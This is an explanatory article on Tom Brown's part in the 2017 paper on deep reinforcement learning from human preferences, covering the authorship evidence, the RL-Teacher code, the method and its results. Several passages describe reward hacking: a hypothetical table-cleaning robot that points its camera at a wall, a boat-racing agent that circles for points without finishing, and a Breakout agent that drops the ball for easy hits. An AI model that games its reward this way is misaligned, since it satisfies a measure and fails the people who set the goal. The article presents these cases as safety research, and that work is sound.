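# Tom Brown and the 2017 Paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences"

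## Brown's route to OpenAI and his part in the paper, 2014 to 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) is a machine learning paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom B. Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. Three of the six did the work at OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, and three at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. They developed a way to train a program to play video games or steer a simulated robot without giving it a score to maximize. People watch short video clips of the program in pairs and pick the better one, and the program trains on a prediction of what those people would prefer. Researchers later applied the same idea to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

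Brown is the third author of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". The documents from 2017 suggest that he was an engineer who built or ran part of the system for collecting human judgments, though even this rests partly on inference. They do not support calling him an inventor of RLHF. Most of the interest in his name comes from his later work. He was lead author of the 2020 paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and then co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Tom Brown* lists him as chief compute officer.

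### Rewards and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem they wanted to solve with a robot that has to clean a table. The robot is the *agent*, the system in training. At each step it receives an observation from its environment, such as a camera image, and sends back an action, such as a movement of the arm. The agent's *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. In ordinary RL, the environment also returns a number, the reward, after each action. The *reward function* is the formula that determines this number. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total has the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. Christiano and colleagues set γ at 0.99 for their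 video games, so a point arriving 100 steps from now is worth about 37 percent of a point now.

The agent learns about its task only through that formula, so somebody has to write it down. This is hard for the table, because the formula can use only what the robot's sensors register, and no sensor registers cleanliness. Suppose a designer settles for giving one point for each second in which the camera detects no crumbs or dishes. The robot can earn points by clearing and wiping the table, but also by sweeping the plates onto the floor or turning its camera to the wall, and it may well discover the camera trick first through trial and error. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for getting a high score on the reward function without the behavior that people wanted.

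In a 2017 interview with Robert Wiblin, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The player is supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon full of targets, which also made the boat go faster, and circled there without ever finishing. Amodei remarked that this was the correct solution if judged by points. He concluded that a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behavior, and that people can look at a reward function, believe they understand it, and be wrong about what it will lead to.

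The problem mostly doesn't arise in games such as chess and Go, because a short script can check who has won. Amodei contrasted these games with a personal assistant that has to arrange someone's life without, say, passing private information to that person's boss. A programmer who tried to write all of that into a formula would take a very long time and probably make a mistake, while a short formula would leave out most of the goal. The 2017 paper was an attempt to avoid this dilemma by learning the reward function from people.

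The problem had become a recognized research topic only a year earlier, with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which Amodei wrote with Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Amodei told Wiblin that he had found earlier writing on AI safety too abstract to act on, and that machine learning researchers largely thought the subject was about machines rising up against their makers. He and his co-authors looked instead for faults that already appeared in small systems and might matter more in powerful ones. A badly specified goal causes some of these, including reward hacking and the damage an agent does to the many things its designer cared about but forgot to mention. A third, which Amodei called scalable supervision, arises because a person who knows exactly what needs doing still doesn't have time to judge every action the system takes. The paper also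 covered systems that have the right goal but still fail, for instance because the world differs from their training data. Amodei gave the example of a speech recognizer that learns from American voices and does terribly on British or Indian ones.

It is debatable whether the paper contributed more through its ideas or through the support it built among researchers. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one of them recalls talking to some twenty researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, to win support for publishing it. The co-founder thinks its list of problems has not held up very well and values the paper more as an exercise in building consensus. It does seem to have helped the 2017 work in that way, by making badly specified goals a respectable topic for machine learning researchers.

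Amodei placed the 2017 paper under two of those headings, reward hacking and scalable supervision. He and Christiano had co-written "Concrete Problems", but Brown had not. They had therefore published on the 2017 paper's question before Brown worked on it with them.

### A startup engineer at OpenAI

Brown came to AI from web companies. In *How I made the switch to AI research*, an undated essay for South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people between careers, he recalls graduating from MIT and spending eight years on startups. One grew to thirty people while he was there, with backing from Y Combinator. Moving into research felt to him like starting over. He set aside three months to see whether he could make any progress. He and other members of the community worked through online courses, including Stanford's course on neural networks for images, and he helped organize a group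 to read papers. After six months, he had a position at OpenAI.

He gave a second account in September 2026, on stage with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. IANS reported it in *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026), though Anthropic's chief executive is Amodei, not Brown. Brown said he began studying AI in 2014, after friends suggested that machines might reach human-level intelligence within their lifetimes. He thought the idea sounded a little crazy, but that if it came true it would be the most important thing ever to happen to humanity, and he started to teach himself. When OpenAI appeared about a year later, he knew some of the people involved, asked whether he could help, and joined as one of the first 20 employees "to do engineering work".

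The essay dates the switch to 2015, and the later account dates the start to 2014. They can both be right, since he may have begun reading about the subject a year before he changed careers. Neither account gives the date he joined OpenAI. By Amodei's count, the laboratory had about 55 people by July 2017, so anyone among its first 20 employees had probably been there for some time when the paper came out.

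The phrase about engineering work is a recollection from roughly a decade later, but it deserves some weight because it is modest and fits everything in the essay about what Brown could do at the time. Engineering was also a less obvious way into the field then than it seems now. One of the co-founders remarks in *Building Anthropic* that people at the time thought AI was work only for researchers and said little about what engineers could contribute.

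### The evidence on authorship

Neither the preprint, including its appendices, nor the body of the conference paper includes a statement of who did what, so any account of Brown's contribution has to rely on indirect evidence.

Brown is listed third of the paper's six authors. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work and the last is often the senior person, but there is no firm rule for the places in between. The order here may also reflect the two laboratories, since each successive pair of names has one person from OpenAI and one from DeepMind. Christiano of OpenAI and Leike of DeepMind come first, then Brown of OpenAI and Martic of DeepMind, and finally Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Amodei, who was building up OpenAI's safety team. That would fit a list of two leads, two people who did much of the building and two senior people, but nobody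 involved explains the order in these documents, and it could have come about in some other way.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," in its NeurIPS 2017 version, lists Brown at Google Brain with the footnote "Work done while at OpenAI." He had therefore changed employers by the time the conference paper took its final form. In *Building Anthropic*, a speaker whom the others call Chris, presumably Chris Olah, also mentions having worked with Tom at Google Brain. The preprint gives only a private email address for Brown and no employer. This doesn't help date his move, because authors can replace a preprint long after they first post it.

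DeepMind's announcement of 12 June 2017, *Learning through human feedback*, is consistent with the footnote. In a closing note, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) describe the research as a collaboration between themselves and "Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, and Tom Brown at OpenAI". This suggests that Brown was still at OpenAI in mid-June and left before the final conference version.

OpenAI published its own announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a day later, and it does not mention Brown. Its three authors, Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, name the three DeepMind researchers as their collaborators. Ray is not an author of the paper, and the byline evidently lists the people who wrote the announcement rather than those who did the research, so Brown's absence is only weak evidence that his part was minor.

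Amodei told Wiblin in an interview that the paper was by "Paul Christiano and I and Tom Brown here, and three people at DeepMind". He also called it a paper "that Paul and I wrote", and said that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due to arrive in a few weeks. So Amodei counted Brown as a co-author but not as a member of the safety team. "Paul and I" may be only shorthand, but the two remarks together suggest that Christiano and Amodei led the project and Brown joined it from elsewhere in the laboratory.

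The most telling detail about Brown's part in the paper is in an appendix, where Christiano and colleagues reprint their instructions to the contractors who compared pairs of clips. The server occasionally ran out of clips, and if no new ones appeared within a couple of minutes, contractors were to "ping @tom on slack", a workplace chat program. The same line appears in the instructions for the simulated robots and in those for the Atari games. The instructions give no surname, but Brown is the only Tom among the authors, and it would be odd to send contractors with a server problem to someone who had nothing to do with the server. So Brown probably kept the feedback system running day to day.

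Brown may also have judged clips. The authors themselves supplied the feedback for some experiments, including the one in which a simulated robot learned to do backflips, but they do not say which of them did.

### RL-Teacher

On 3 August 2017, OpenAI announced RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the system, in *Gathering human feedback*. OpenAI described three parts: a reward model that learns to predict what a person would approve of and can plug into any agent; an example agent with a choice of three ready-made training algorithms; and a web application in which people compare clips. Excluding the agents, the code was less than 1,000 lines of Python.

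The *rl-teacher* code is short. A simulated robot gathers experience much faster than anyone can watch it, so the software has to select a few moments, turn them into video, upload the video for viewing in a browser, wait for a person's judgment, and send it back to a training run that is still in progress. The README, the code's documentation, takes new users through one such run with a simulated arm. The agent first moves at random while the program cuts and uploads clips. Training then stops until the user has judged 175 pairs. The reward model trains on those judgments, the agent begins to learn, and the user gets a new pair to compare every few seconds. One of the contributors used the system to teach a two-legged simulated walker something like ballet.

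Brown probably published and maintained RL-Teacher. SourcePulse, a directory of open-source projects, lists the *rl-teacher* repository under the GitHub name "nottombrown", and the private email address that Brown gave on the preprint begins with the same word. A helper script that the README asks users to download for machines without a monitor is also under that name.

The project is under Brown's name, but the acknowledgments in its README credit several other people, so he was not necessarily its sole or even its main programmer. Christiano and Amodei receive thanks "for the design of this system" and for encouraging an open-source version. Max Harms "wrote substantial portions of the system". He integrated and tuned one of the training algorithms, added many features, and trained the ballet dancer. Kevin Frans had written the code that algorithm came from, and Catherine Olsson greatly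 improved the documentation and made the program easier to use. Acknowledgments tend to be generous, so the exact shares may have been different.

The paper covers seven Atari games as well as the simulated robots, but RL-Teacher was released for the robots, and its README refers anyone interested in Atari to a separate project by Harms. RL-Teacher is therefore not simply the code behind the paper's results. Some of it may have come straight from the original system and some may have been new, but the README does not distinguish between them.

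Brown probably worked on the project as an engineer, particularly on the feedback interface. OpenAI had hired him for engineering, contractors probably went to him when the clips ran out, and he then released a public version of the interface. This evidence does not prove who wrote which part of the original program, and Brown may also have run experiments or helped with the algorithm. No document from 2017 records him doing either, and the only one that assigns credit for the design, on Brown's own GitHub account, credits Christiano and Amodei.

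## How the 2017 method learns a goal from comparisons

### Earlier ways of learning from human judgments

The 2017 paper's basic idea, training agents on people's judgments of their behavior, was several years old, though researchers had applied it only to small tasks. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, in which a person watches the agent live and presses one key to approve of its behavior and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict this feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards as ordinary RL does, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later effects.

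Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The other learning programs in the comparison cleared five or fewer at that stage, although the best of them reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. TAMER learned quickly but needed a person watching, and Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps, which at 15 steps a second is more than 900 hours of play. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of TAMER with deep neural networks that did learn an Atari game, Bowling, from the screen image.

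In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli described a program that learns from comparisons. It shows an expert two short stretches of behavior that start from the same state, the expert picks the one closer to the desired behavior, and the program infers which policy the expert has in mind. The four test tasks included balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. In the tests, a second program that already had a good policy acted as the expert instead of a person.

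In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had the expert judge only whether each whole run was better than the best one so far. About 15 answers were enough to get an underpowered car up a hill, and about 15 to set the drug doses in a simulated cancer treatment. A program again stood in for the expert. The researchers noted that an expert might dislike a run because of some fragment of it, but they left judgments of fragments to later work.

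Two years later Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, added a model of the user's mistakes and taught a small humanoid robot simple movements. In tests with simulated users and an agent moving around a grid, the program learned more slowly when its model understated the users' reliability. It therefore showed them less informative behavior, and they then made more mistakes.

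Wilson's policies and Akrour's scores were both built on weighted sums of a modest number of features, such as the angle of the pole or the share of time spent in a given situation. Such sums work for a cart and a pole, but no weighted sum of pixels will distinguish a hit from a miss in a video game. A deep network can learn the distinction, but it needs many more examples. Using short clips made it practical to collect them, since whole runs take a long time to watch. By their own estimate, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, using less than ten times as much human time. Unlike Wilson, they didn't require both clips to start from the same state, which is hard to arrange in a complicated environment.

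They wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's two papers and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. They described their new contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep RL and to much more complex behavior, which fairly describes the difference from the earlier work.

### The training loop

The 2017 method has two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, and three processes that run at the same time. In one, the agent acts and learns. At each step, the reward model computes a number from the observation and the action, which the RL algorithm uses as the reward in place of one from the environment. For Atari, the input is the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

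Meanwhile, another process cuts the agent's recent behavior into clips and sends them to a person in pairs, through the web application described earlier. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". The program discards the pairs marked "can't tell" and stores every other answer as a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the two clips and μ divides a weight of 1 between them. If the person prefers the first clip, μ(1) = 1 and μ(2) = 0. If the person marks a tie, each clip gets 0.5.

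Since the two clips usually start from different situations, one agent may have been luckier before its clip began. Contractors had instructions to ignore this and judge only what they saw happen. They were not to give an agent credit for having more lives left or being on a more advanced level.

The remaining process refits the reward model to the answers collected so far and sends the updated model back to the agent. In the Atari games, it used only the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones would still have enough influence as the total grew. The loop is still in use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) alternates between the same two updates to train a simulated robot arm, with a vision-language model supplying the judgments.

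At the start there is no useful reward model, so people first compare clips of random behavior, as in RL-Teacher's example run. For the simulated robots, these comparisons made up a quarter of the total, or 175 out of 700. The Atari runs used 500, and the reward model trained on them before the agent began learning. Otherwise the agent might have learned a bad policy from meaningless rewards and never recovered.

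Because the reward model is continually refitted, the same move can earn a high reward now and a low one an hour later. Many RL algorithms work best when the reward function doesn't change. One that replays stored experience, for example, will train on outdated rewards unless it recomputes them. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. For Atari they chose advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which a second output estimates how much reward to expect. A2C learns from new play, five steps at a time from each of 16 copies of the game, so its rewards come from a recent version of the reward model.

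For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. This limit normally keeps the agent trying different actions, but it may not be enough when the reward is changing, since the agent can settle on one behavior before the reward model has learned the goal. They therefore raised the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random, and left the other settings at values known to work for ordinary RL.

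### Turning choices into rewards

People choose between whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The link between the two is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ = Σₜ r̂(oₜ¹, aₜ¹) and R₂ = Σₜ r̂(oₜ², aₜ²)

In this formula, r̂ is the reward model, and oₜ¹ and aₜ¹ are the observation and action at step t of the first clip. Σₜ sums over all steps of a clip, so R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The symbol ≻ means "preferred to", and P̂ is the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip to the second.

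Suppose the rewards in the first clip add up to 2 and those in the second add up to 1. Since exp(2) is 7.389 and exp(1) is 2.718, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718) = 0.731. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

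The reward model then has to fit the answers. Training adjusts it to make the following cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ(1) log P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] + μ(2) log P̂[σ² ≻ σ¹]]

The sum runs over every stored triple, and log is the natural logarithm. If the person chose the first clip, only the first term counts, and the loss is small when the predicted probability of that choice is high. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of training as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting a yes or no, and the procedure here is also standard apart from the neural network inside it.

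A comparison doesn't show which moment of a clip earned the preference, so the network has to learn this from many comparisons. If people keep preferring clips in which an enemy ship explodes, whatever else happens in them, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to give a high reward to the frames with the explosion. TAMER used timing to solve a similar problem. In the car task, it spread the feedback from each key press over the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

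The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up what happens in it, regardless of the order of events or where the agent ends up. But a person might reasonably mark down a clip that ends with a missile about to hit the ship, even though nothing bad has happened yet. Contractors were told to judge only visible events, which pushed them toward judging the way the formula assumes. People may not generally judge this way, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines how different assumptions about their judgments affect which reward function can be recovered, even from unlimited data.

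### Allowing for mistakes

In the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks toward zero as the gap between the clips grows. Wilson's model of the expert had the same property, and *Programming by Feedback* assumed no errors beyond a certain gap. But people press the wrong key or stop paying attention even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. Each clip gets half of those, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × P̂ + 0.05.

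For the two clips above, that is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss is −log 0.708 = 0.345. If the person prefers the second, it is −log 0.292 = 1.231. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.788. It would be 0.693 if the model had rated the clips equally, so training on ties moves their totals closer together.

The adjustment matters most when the gap is large. Suppose the totals are 10 and 0, and a contractor picks the worse clip by accident. Under the plain formula, the probability of that answer is about 0.00005 and the loss is about 10, and a wider gap would increase the loss. With the 10 percent assumption, the probability of either answer can't fall below 0.05, so the loss from a mistaken answer never exceeds −log 0.05, or about 3.0. At this gap, the answer's effect on the reward model is also more than a thousand times weaker than under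 the plain formula.

However, the program can't distinguish an accidental answer from a justified correction. If the reward model is badly wrong about a pair, a correct answer will affect it as little as a mistaken one would. The assumption is likely to help only if unexpected answers to obvious-looking pairs are more often careless than correct, which seems likelier once the reward model has become reasonably accurate.

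### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the zero point of the reward. If two clips of 25 steps each again have totals of 2 and 1, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the totals to 27 and 26. The gap stays at 1, so the prediction is still 0.731. Adding a constant c to each step of a clip with k steps multiplies its exponential by exp(kc). When both clips have the same length, this factor appears in every term of the formula and cancels. If one clip had 20 steps and the other 25, the gap would shift by 5c, and the comparisons would provide some information about c.

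*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons and under suitable conditions, the estimated reward approaches the true one up to an additive constant, which more data can't determine.

Adding a constant to every predicted reward doesn't change how well the rewards fit the comparisons, but it can change what the agent learns to do. In a game that the agent can end early, adding 1 per step encourages it to stay alive, while subtracting 1 encourages it to die quickly. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by hiding the ends of games from the agent and letting the robots' runs continue after a fall. A large constant could still make learning harder, so they shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Rescaling doesn't change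 which policy is best, but it let them keep the training settings that worked with the games' real rewards.

### Choosing which clips to show

A person can compare only a tiny part of what the agent does, so the program has to choose which parts to show. To help it choose, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models instead of one. Each model learned from its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared several times and others not at all. They held back about 37 percent of the data for each model to check for overfitting, which means memorizing particular answers instead of learning a pattern. The agent's reward is the average of the three models' outputs, each normalized separately.

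The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it will show. In the published conference version, Christiano and colleagues say these come from the agent's latest behavior. Each reward model predicts which clip the person will prefer in every pair, and the person sees the pairs for which the predictions vary most. If the three models give the first clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the person's answer can help correct at least two of them. If all three give 0.5, the pair has no priority, since the clips may be equally good. OpenAI's announcement blurs this distinction between disagreement and uncertainty by describing the relevant pairs as those where the agent is "most uncertain about which is better".

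Wilson and colleagues had already chosen questions by disagreement, and their results show that the benefit of careful selection depended on the task. With the car on the hill, matching 50 well-chosen questions took more than 500 random ones, but on the bicycle and in one other task careful selection made little difference. A strategy more elaborate than disagreement chose those 50 questions. It estimated how much each answer would change the program's beliefs and took about ten times as long to compute. Christiano and colleagues would also have preferred to estimate the value of each answer. They called their own rule a crude approximation, and their tests of the separate components support that description. Researchers were still working on how to select questions in 2025, when *SENIOR* proposed another method for robots.

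They asked for comparisons throughout training, but at a falling rate. Early answers help the agent start in the right direction, but a reward model trained only on the agent's clumsy early behavior may be wrong about the skilled behavior that comes later. For the robots, the rate after T frames was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), so it fell to half its initial value after two million frames and a quarter after six million. The Atari schedule used the same formula with five million instead of two million. With real people the schedule was only approximate, because contractors worked at uneven rates.

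## What the 2017 experiments found

In 2023 Jan Leike told Wiblin, on the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that when the project began he had thought it more likely than not that they "wouldn't be able to make it work that well" in the time they had. He was looking back six years and explaining why he had become optimistic, so he may have remembered his doubts as stronger than they were. But he had reason to doubt, because deep RL often failed even with a correct reward function, and this agent would have to learn from a rough and changing estimate of one.

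### Hiding the true reward

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that researchers already used to compare RL algorithms. Each came with a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to grade it. They compared agents trained on contractors' answers, on synthetic feedback, and on the true reward, as in ordinary RL. For synthetic feedback, a program immediately answered each query by picking the clip with the higher true reward. If an agent trained this way did badly, human error couldn't be the cause. They hoped to come close to ordinary RL, not to beat it.

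Even with the reward withheld, other features of the tasks could reveal the goal. If a run ended whenever a walking robot fell over, a reward model that had learned nothing and gave one point per step would still teach the robot to balance. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their reason for hiding the ends of games and letting the robots' runs continue after a fall. They instead added a penalty for falling to the true reward, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons. In the Atari games they also concealed lost lives and blacked out the score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, because a network could have learned to read these displays.

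The researchers also removed the standard penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the joints) from the robots' true reward. People can't see torques in a video, so this made the comparison with human feedback fairer, but it also meant that the robot experiments didn't test goals that people can't see.

### Simulated robots

The robot tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged robot called Ant run. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so 700 comparisons took between 35 minutes and an hour. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. Human feedback ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient, depending on the task.

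Human feedback did clearly better than synthetic feedback on Ant, which was an exception. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots or neither were upright. Learning to stand first apparently made it easier to learn to run. RL researchers call this *reward shaping*, which means giving credit for steps toward a goal as well as for the goal itself. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. So human feedback helped partly because the researchers had given the contractors a good teaching strategy.

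More surprisingly, agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model gives credit to anything that high reward usually follows, so the agent gets rewarded earlier. One anonymous reviewer, in the reports that NIPS (2017) published, found the result hard to accept, arguing that agents trained on synthetic answers should do strictly worse because those answers contain only part of the information in the true reward. That doesn't quite follow, since a reward with less information can still be easier to learn from.

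The reviewer was right to ask for more analysis, though. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that the difference might instead come from the scale of the rewards or from the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions. In the appendix, they describe adding this bonus when the agent learned from the reward model, so the two groups of agents may have differed in more than their source of reward. None of their experiments distinguishes between these explanations.

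Each human curve also shows only a single run, whereas each synthetic curve for the robots averages five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, a critique of experimental practice in the field, warns that variation between runs can make reported results hard to interpret. On one robot, Hopper, one contractor's departure from the schedule made progress visibly irregular. The general finding that human feedback works is fairly safe because it holds across many tasks, but the size of the gap between human and synthetic feedback on any one task is much less certain.

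An author also supplied the feedback for two of the eight tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The evidence that non-experts can train the robots therefore comes from the other six, where the contractors knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm.

### Atari games

The paper appears to contain a copying error about the Atari experiments. It gives 5,500 human comparisons and then 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic ones, the same synthetic numbers as in the robot experiments. These can't be right, since each Atari run began with 500 comparisons before the agent started learning. A few lines later, Christiano and colleagues describe results "with only 3,300 such labels". The follow-up study by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, lists the 2017 scores under 3,300 and 5,500 comparisons. There was probably also a larger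 set of comparisons, because the 2017 paper mentions a Breakout score of 50 "with enough labels", and both listed Breakout scores are 20.

The table gives the scores that Ibarz and colleagues list, next to the 2017 paper's own comparison with ordinary RL. Their list omits the seventh game, Space Invaders, where the agent trained on synthetic feedback never matched ordinary RL but often passed the first level.

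| Game | Score with 3,300 synthetic comparisons | Score with 5,500 | Against ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Clearly worse |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Both had difficulty |

On most games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of synthetic ones, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suspected that human feedback fell short because of mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and uneven working hours, which could concentrate the answers in a few stages of the agent's development. Each human result comes from a single run.

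Enduro is a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that starts with random actions almost never passes one, so it rarely earns a reward to learn from. Contractors tended to prefer any clip that showed progress toward passing, which gave the agent a way to improve, and the agent trained on their preferences beat the one trained on the true reward. Leike and colleagues called the result superhuman in DeepMind's announcement. However, the human feedback had made up for a weakness of one particular RL algorithm. According to the paper, DQN, another RL algorithm, reached a similar level from the true reward. When Ibarz and colleagues switched to DQN, synthetic comparisons alone produced scores of 1,400 to 1,600.

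By contrast, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their color. Christiano and colleagues thought the clips, which lasted under two seconds, might be too confusing to judge. Ibarz and colleagues later found some support for this. Over 25 steps, the length of a clip, the rewards from a model trained on human answers didn't reflect small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one block or two, while those from a model trained on synthetic answers did. Over 1,000 steps, the rewards from both models followed the real score well. The agents in this later study had also learned from recordings of an expert player, so its findings don't fully explain the 2017 failure.

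DeepMind's announcement lists Breakout and Qbert as games where the system failed to work at all. For Breakout, this presumably refers to the run with human feedback, since the agents trained on synthetic feedback did improve. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues gave contractors similar instructions and saw a possible reason for the failure. The contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. Reward shaping had helped with Ant and Enduro, but in Breakout it encouraged the wrong behavior.

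### New behaviors and what they cost

The more important test was whether people could teach behaviors that had no reward function, since an agent can learn a game like Pong from its score. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright, in under an hour. They taught another robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. It did this for a substantial part of each game but had trouble when the background changed.

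For comparison, OpenAI also tried writing a reward function for the backflip. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height, the effort in its joints and its backward movement. It took two hours to write, about twice as long as giving the feedback, and OpenAI judged the resulting flip much less elegant than the one trained from feedback. This is only one task, and the people who judged the flips had built the feedback method. Still, anyone can recognize a good backflip, while finding that formula would probably take a lot of trial and error.

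Later attempts at the same task had mixed results. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compared its own method with the 2017 one, which managed only one backflip after 350 human comparisons. That is well under half the number used in 2017, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a Hopper robot that learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. The robot's reward model took earlier moments into account. An agent whose reward depended only on the current moment failed because one moment doesn't show how many turns the robot has already made, a limit that more comparisons would not have removed.

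The authors supplied the feedback for all three new behaviors, so the paper doesn't support the suggestion in DeepMind's announcement that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert could teach a backflip. The contractors' instructions do include an entry for keeping level in Enduro, so the team may have planned or tried a version with contractors, but the published result used the authors' feedback. Contractors might have done just as well with the backflip, which is easy to recognize, but the experiment didn't test this.

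In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of a typical Atari run. Renting a machine with one graphics processor for a day cost about $25, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, assuming five hours of work at the US minimum wage. At the contractors' pace of three to five seconds per answer, the labor would cost between $30 and $50. The estimate covers only a single successful run. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would soon bring little benefit, because computing already cost about as much as the human labor. The conference version omits this argument.

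"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says that people judged less than 1 percent of the agent's behavior, which is correct for Atari. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55 percent. DeepMind's announcement puts the share at about 0.1 percent, which seems too low. For the backflip, people compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips. That is 45 minutes of video from roughly 70 hours of simulated experience, or just over 1 percent.

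Leike and colleagues thought that even several hundred comparisons would be too many for real-world problems. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued that the 2017 method needed so many comparisons partly because its RL algorithms can't reuse old experience. Their own system reused old experience and recalculated the stored rewards whenever the reward model changed.

### Removing one part at a time

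Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. All of them used synthetic feedback (700 comparisons for the robots and about 5,500 for Atari), so they show what helps the reward model learn but provide little evidence about what helps people judge.

The method of selecting clips turned out to matter least. Some tasks went better when the program chose clips at random instead of choosing those on which its three reward models disagreed. Another test combined random clips with a single reward model. Ibarz and colleagues later stopped using three models because choosing clips by disagreement brought no improvement and slowed training. Christiano and colleagues also tested removing the reward model's penalty on large weights, which guards against overfitting, but they plotted the result without discussing it.

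Clip length mattered a great deal. When the researchers cut each clip to a single step on the robot tasks, they found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more informative than short ones, but less informative per frame. People also needed some time to understand what they were looking at, so very short clips saved them hardly any effort. The researchers used clips of one to two seconds as a compromise.

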